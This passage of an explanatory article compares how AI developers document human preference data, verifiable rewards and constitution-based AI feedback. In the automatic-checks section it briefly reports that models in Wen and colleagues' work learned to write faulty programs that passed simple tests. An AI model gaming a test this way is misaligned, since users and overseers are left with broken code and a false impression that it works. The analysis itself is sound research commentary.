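| GPT (OpenAI) | Rankings for InstructGPT; GPT-4 used additional comparisons | Detailed in 2022, nothing new since |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Choices between two replies in 2022; Claude 3 and 4 also used people's choices | Detailed in 2022, later only that outside platforms manage the workers |
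| Gemini (Google) | People compared answers and commented on individual ones | General statements about diversity and good practice |
| Llama (Meta) | About 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2; Llama 3 added human edits | Screening for Llama 2, perhaps only of people who wrote answers |
| Gemma (Google) | People compared pairs of answers | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | People ranked several answers for Qwen2 | Nothing |

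For Llama 2, Meta collected more than eight times as many comparisons as Anthropic had a year earlier, but did not report how many people made them or who they were. Annotators also marked how much better their chosen answer was, which Anthropic had recorded but not used. Meta trained the reward model to leave larger gaps between scores when the difference was large. But the lowest option, "negligibly better/unsure", did not separate annotators who found two answers about equally good from those who didn't know which was better.

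Developers and researchers still call RLHF dominant. The documents support this in the sense that most major models go through a stage of training on preferences, but they don't support the claim that most of the judgments in that stage come from people. Meta said that models generated most of Llama 3's training data, and OpenAI added synthetic comparisons about made-up information to the data for GPT-4's reward model. Claude 4's documentation still describes workers choosing between outputs, but not how much influence those choices have. Lambert notes that people now also do other work for developers, such as writing prompts and creating tasks that are hard for the best models.

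### Automatic checks

For some tasks, developers can replace human judgments with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a math answer is correct. Developers can train directly on the result, called a verifiable reward, without an annotator or a reward model. This removes the third link in the chain, along with the kind of overoptimization that comes from errors in a learned score.

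Developers can also use such checks to build comparisons without anyone judging the answers. Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean in all lowercase letters. The developer generates one answer with the lowercase instruction and another without it. A short program confirms which one complies, and the answer generated with the instruction becomes the preferred one. Training on these pairs doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended behavior.

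Someone still has to choose what an automatic reward checks. The lowercase test, for instance, does not measure the quality of the ocean description. Wen and colleagues' models learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests, so an automatic reward can fail in much the same way as a careless annotator. With an automatic test, however, anyone who has access can read it, rerun it and get the same result.

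Automatic checks also change which questions are left for people. Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, as with the tone of a reply or the quality of a poem. The first link is usually strongest for questions with a right answer. As checks take over those questions, a growing share of the remaining human comparisons will concern taste, values and harm. Developers may then collect fewer comparisons but find that the first link is a bigger problem in them.

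### Written principles and AI feedback

AI feedback replaces the annotator with a language model, which usually judges answers against written principles. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2 calls such a list of principles a constitution and contrasts its "explicit values" with the values that human feedback determines implicitly. The constitution draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encourages attention to non-Western perspectives. Model-written examples can also teach reasoning models to apply a company's policies in the intermediate steps they write before answering.

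This method no longer depends on annotators having a stable view on each pair of answers. The people who write the principles do need views, but unlike someone paid to compare two answers, they can discuss a principle, look at its consequences and revise it. Developers already had much of this influence over the model through the instructions they gave annotators, and a published constitution makes it easier to see.

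Principles that come from the public also depend on whether people answer consistently. For Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. Chalkidis thinks it most likely came from a project in which participants said that AI systems should adapt to people with disabilities. If those participants would have answered differently a month later, or if the question had been worded differently, that matters as much for a principle as for a comparison. It may matter more, because one principle can affect millions of judgments.

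The second link now depends on how the language model acting as judge interprets its principles. When the principle is to prefer the more helpful answer, the model has to interpret "helpful", as Anthropic's early annotators did. Developers can easily measure a model's consistency, because repeating a question to a model costs much less than repeating it to a person. But Tiwari's judges gave nearly the same scores each time while agreeing only weakly with people, so consistency is not enough. Developers still need careful human judgments to check whether a judge applies a principle as its writers intended.

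Principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict, and Chalkidis found that developers rarely explain which comes first when they do. OpenAI described its priorities for InstructGPT's annotators, but Chalkidis found none in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 and later models. If the principles don't settle a conflict, the language model's choice of answer settles it each time, and the developer may not know how.

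| Source of the reward | Whose view must exist | What must capture that view | What must learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | The annotator's | The instructions and the form | The reward model, or the policy itself |
| Automatic checks | That of whoever decides what to test | The test | The policy |
| AI feedback with principles | That of whoever writes the principles | The wording and the judge's interpretation | A reward model, or the policy itself |

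*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025) introduces an algorithm that derives a short list of written principles from a set of comparisons. If annotators tended to choose longer or more flattering answers, that tendency may appear in the list as a rule, and a developer can decide whether to keep it. The list can't show whether the annotators would stand by their choices, but they could read it and say whether they agree.

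For about half of the model families, Chalkidis found no statement of who had chosen the objectives, and inferred that the development team most likely chose them on the company's behalf. OpenAI has published a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. Lambert points out that outsiders still can't check how such a document shapes the training data, or whether the trained model reflects what the annotators were told.
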